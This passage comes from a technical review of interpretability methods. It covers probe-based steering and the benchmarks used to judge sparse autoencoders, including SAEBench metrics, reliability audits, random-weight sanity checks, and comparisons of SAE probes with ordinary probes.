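This succeeded in 100% of cases on all four datasets tested, both towards and away from the concept. The formula solves for the push that gives the desired reading, so even a probe trained on random labels would score 100%. The median push size was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the dataset and direction, but the largest was 249.

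Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the probe's target doesn't guarantee good text, so they also had a language model judge the steered output without being told which method produced it. They used 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds each. Their probe controlled sentiment more strongly than GCS, another way of estimating concept directions, and produced text of comparable quality.

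RAPTOR was also the more accurate probe, averaging 86.6% against 84.9% for GCS at each method's best layer. Greater accuracy and better steering therefore went together, but with only two methods and one concept this could easily be a coincidence. Comparing RAPTOR's steering with that of the difference of means would have been more informative. The difference of means was about four points less accurate than RAPTOR in the same benchmark, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that it might still have steered better.

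## Quality scores for sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from a model's hidden states without labels, in the hope that many of them will match concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the directions against, so researchers judge SAEs by proxies. Some proxies rank SAEs fairly well, but others can rank worse SAEs above better ones. Even an SAE with good scores may be no more useful than an ordinary probe.

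### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, called latents, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, so apart from the constant $b_d$, the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active (above zero). Training minimises

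$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The training loss for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one term that penalises reconstruction errors and another that favours using few latents. SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers, often have 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with perhaps 20 to 200 active for any one token.

Later designs differ mostly in how they keep the number of active latents low. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also nest smaller SAEs inside the full one and train each to reconstruct the hidden state by itself.

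Quality scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are all based on the idea that a hidden state is a sum of a few feature directions, chosen from many more features than the state has dimensions. If so, an SAE that rebuilds hidden states from a few latents has presumably found those features. But an SAE with unlimited latents could give every hidden state its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

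A more realistic problem is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept would have to activate both on the word "pig". If it learns latents for "pig" and "mammal except pigs" instead, it can activate only one. The reconstruction is just as good, but anyone using the second latent to detect mammals will miss pigs.

### The SAEBench metrics

Because of such problems, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, scored SAEs on eight metrics:

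| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the hidden state |
| Automated interpretability | how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a written description of it |
| Sparse probing | how well a few latents detect a concept |
| Feature absorption | how often the main latents for a word's first letter fail because other latents have absorbed part of the concept |
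| RAVEL | whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether removing latents stops a biased classifier from using, for example, gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's probe more than the others |

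In an evaluation of over 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs, better reconstruction didn't reliably come with better results on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed hidden states slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity.

A sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only a few latents. For each concept, researchers calculate every latent's average activation on examples with the concept and on examples without it. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference between these averages and fit a logistic regression to them. The score is the regression's accuracy on test examples. With $k=1$, the setting Karvonen and colleagues focus on, the score is high only if a single latent comes close to representing the concept.

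The original version in SAEBench uses five datasets, and its scores were so close together that they barely distinguished the SAEs. SAEBench later added a second version, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets and tunes each probe's regularisation on held-out data.

### Noise between repeated runs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the SAEBench metrics that aim to measure overall quality. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench. The first test ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise.

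| Metric | Average score | Variation (%) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23 | 0.083 |

Variation is the standard deviation $s$ divided by the average score. The last column applies to two SAEs that have each had one evaluation. It is the difference that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time,

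$$t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $t$ is 2.78 because $s$ comes from only five runs. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score itself. With ten removed, the required difference of about 0.04 is larger than the average score of 0.025.

The percentages make the probing metrics look slightly better than they are, because accuracy never gets close to zero. In a separate test, an SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes and the trained SAE scored 0.881, so the useful range of scores is fairly narrow.

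Changing the seed also doesn't show how much a score depends on the choice of datasets. Over five runs of the original sparse probing at $k=1$, an SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756 and one with 65,000 averaged 0.722. On sae-probes, both scored 0.763. The smaller SAE's advantage is repeatable, but it may exist only on the five datasets used in the original sparse probing.

### Scores during training

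In the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing and automated interpretability improved with training. SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed. SCR also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs with the standard ten latents removed.

Chanin says the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. This claim is too strong, because the measured trends leave out the first 100 million tokens, and an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics when the test removed ten latents.

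It is also possible that longer training does make an SAE worse at what these metrics measure. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR scores fell as most kinds of SAE got wider. They suggested that broad latents had split into narrower ones, which would make a concept harder to isolate. The training test can't rule out a similar effect from longer training.

A harder test used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one training setting, each trained from three random seeds. Chanin calculated how much of each score's variance came from the version and how much from the seed or the point in training. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores: four basic measures (such as reconstruction error), sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL disentanglement. Noise alone would reach that 20% level in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

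For the original sparse probing at $k=1$, the autoencoder version accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the training seed for 71%. A different version scored highest with each seed. A team that trained each version once and kept the one with the highest score would therefore mostly be selecting a favorable seed.

### SAEs trained on known features

The third test used artificial hidden states, for which the true features were known. The data contained 16,384 features, each with a random direction and its own frequency. Many belonged to trees in which a feature could be active only if its parent was. Each hidden state was a constant plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

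Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for about the most common quarter of the features. To measure feature recovery, Chanin paired each SAE direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_{\pi(j)}$, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity, and averaged over the $m$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \big|\cos(w_j,\, d_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

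An SAE that recovered its features perfectly would score 1. Chanin then built artificial versions of the benchmarks. Some probes had to detect a single feature and others a combination, because a concept such as "the letter L" may cover separate features for the capital and lowercase letters.

The table gives Spearman correlations between each benchmark score and feature recovery across the 35 SAEs. The settings are the number of latents used for probing (1, 4 or 16) or removed for TPP and SCR (10, 100 or 500).

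| Benchmark | Lowest setting | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | -0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | -0.15 | -0.64 |

Sparse probing is a useful guide here. The 95% interval around 0.87 is about 0.76 to 0.93, although SAEs of the same design aren't fully independent.

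The drop to 0.49 for single features is probably a ceiling effect. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had a probing accuracy above 0.99, while feature recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Combinations of features are harder to detect, and for them the correlation kept rising with $k$.

SCR's change of sign is too large to be noise, since the confidence interval around 0.65 is roughly 0.40 to 0.81 and the one around -0.64 is -0.80 to -0.39. A researcher who chose SAEs by their SCR scores with 500 latents removed would tend to choose the worse ones. Even with ten latents removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features.

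TPP did not correlate with recovery at its standard setting of ten, and it correlated better when the test used features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to represent. Chanin advises researchers to avoid both SCR and TPP. This somewhat weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because these are two of the five metrics on which they did best.

Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so it can't detect problems in the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, so that the latents no longer matched their directions, sparse probing scores and the automated interpretability score barely changed, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing an SAE whose directions will be used to steer a model.

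Chanin also measured whether the latents were active at the right times, using F1, which penalizes both missed and false activations. Sparse probing tracked this less well. Its correlation with F1 was at most 0.52, and -0.22 for single features with 16 latents. Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it tracks either ground-truth measure, which is a lenient standard.

The artificial data may also differ from a real model in ways that matter. Chanin repeated the test on three variations of the data, and SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from -0.10 to 0.90. Chanin says sampling noise in the tasks can't explain such a wide range. But each variation had only five trained SAEs, and the difference between those two correlations isn't statistically significant by Fisher's formula.

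RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so this method can't validate them. The training tests used only Gemma-2-2B, and the 12 Matryoshka runs were short, at 300 million tokens each.

### Agreement between metrics

If several metrics measure SAE quality, they should rank SAEs similarly. On the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, the metrics' rankings had an average pairwise Spearman correlation of 0.44. On the four similar Matryoshka versions, the average was only 0.08. Even the rankings from two versions of sparse probing, one using a single latent and the other using ten, had a correlation of -0.4.

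Any single correlation over four SAEs is weak evidence, and a narrow range of quality would lower all the correlations. The similar SAEs might be equally good, in which case they would have no true ranking. But reconstruction error put them in the same order with all three training seeds, so they do differ in some way. Researchers who develop SAEs mostly compare small changes like these, and the metrics are least consistent for such comparisons.

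### SAEs with random parts

A good score may not require a fully trained SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. One version had a frozen decoder. Another had a frozen encoder, which could learn only when each latent should switch on. In a third, soft-frozen version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

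The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in hidden states that the reconstruction captures.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
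| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The researchers conclude that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs, based on scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But these comparisons use whichever frozen version did best on each metric. The frozen decoder almost matches the trained SAE on probing with one latent but scores 17 points lower on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder matches it on RAVEL but scores 6 points lower on probing.

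Across two designs and three model layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $w_0$ is almost at right angles to any given feature $f$. Training can turn it into

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

which keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of getting within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is probably true, but a direction can carry a lot of information about a feature without matching it that closely.

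The frozen decoder isn't an ideal control for sparse probing either, because the probe uses only the encoder, which is still free to learn. The frozen encoder is a fairer test. At $k=1$, its accuracy was 13.8 points above chance, which is surprisingly high for random directions, compared with 22.1 for the trained SAE. The researchers' explanation is that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by luck. A sparse probing score of 0.70 is therefore much less impressive than the chance level of 0.50 suggests.

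Chanin's SAE with random weights, with only a single threshold fitted to the data, did clearly worse than a trained SAE on all six benchmarks. On RAVEL, for example, it scored 0.291, compared with 0.697 for the trained SAE. The two studies are compatible if the metrics separate trained SAEs well from random ones but only poorly from partly trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested reconstruction on artificial data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were common ones.

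A high explained variance therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features, but it may still help to rank SAEs. The researchers trained the same four designs at two levels of sparsity on the benchmark that Chanin's audit used, which has more realistic artificial data. Across those eight SAEs, explained variance and feature recovery have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, calculated from the published scores.

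### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Even a perfect ranking of SAEs wouldn't show that the best one is worth using. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. The SAE probes were trained on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the hidden state directly.

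For each task, the researchers picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and then measured its AUROC on test data. Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would have favoured SAEs, because some probes in a large enough collection will score well by chance. The researchers ran the validation-based selection once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes included. With SAE probes included, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

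SAEs were expected to help more under difficult conditions, but on average they brought no improvement when training data was scarce or classes were unequal in size. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French.

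Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes used latents from every token, whereas the main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAE probes that used every token, these beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, so most of the apparent gain had come from the weaker baseline.

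SAEs also looked promising for finding flaws in datasets. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded to punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They later found that logistic regression also revealed this flaw.

In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, one SAE latent did better than logistic regression on sentences that seemed to be mislabelled. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. SAEs do have a practical advantage in this kind of work, because public SAE libraries already contain written descriptions of many latents.

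Newer sparse autoencoder designs haven't clearly improved probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in 2025 and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. According to Chanin, the team's results on a safety-related probing task agreed with those of Kantamneni and colleagues and with AxBench's finding that simpler methods steer better. Two of the DeepMind authors also worked on the Kantamneni paper, so the confirmation isn't entirely independent.

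Many of these critics develop SAEs themselves, and they don't reject the method. Korznikov and colleagues say their paper criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues cite three earlier papers in which SAEs helped with a practical task, such as removing bias from a classifier, though each studied a single example. They also cite Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE probes using latents from every token beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. But the ordinary probes used only a single token, so that comparison had the same weakness as the earlier one.

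Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing performance is only a proxy for how useful an SAE is. All 113 of their tasks had labels, the setting where an ordinary probe is strongest. An SAE might be more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, and neither sparse probing nor a comparison with logistic regression measures that.
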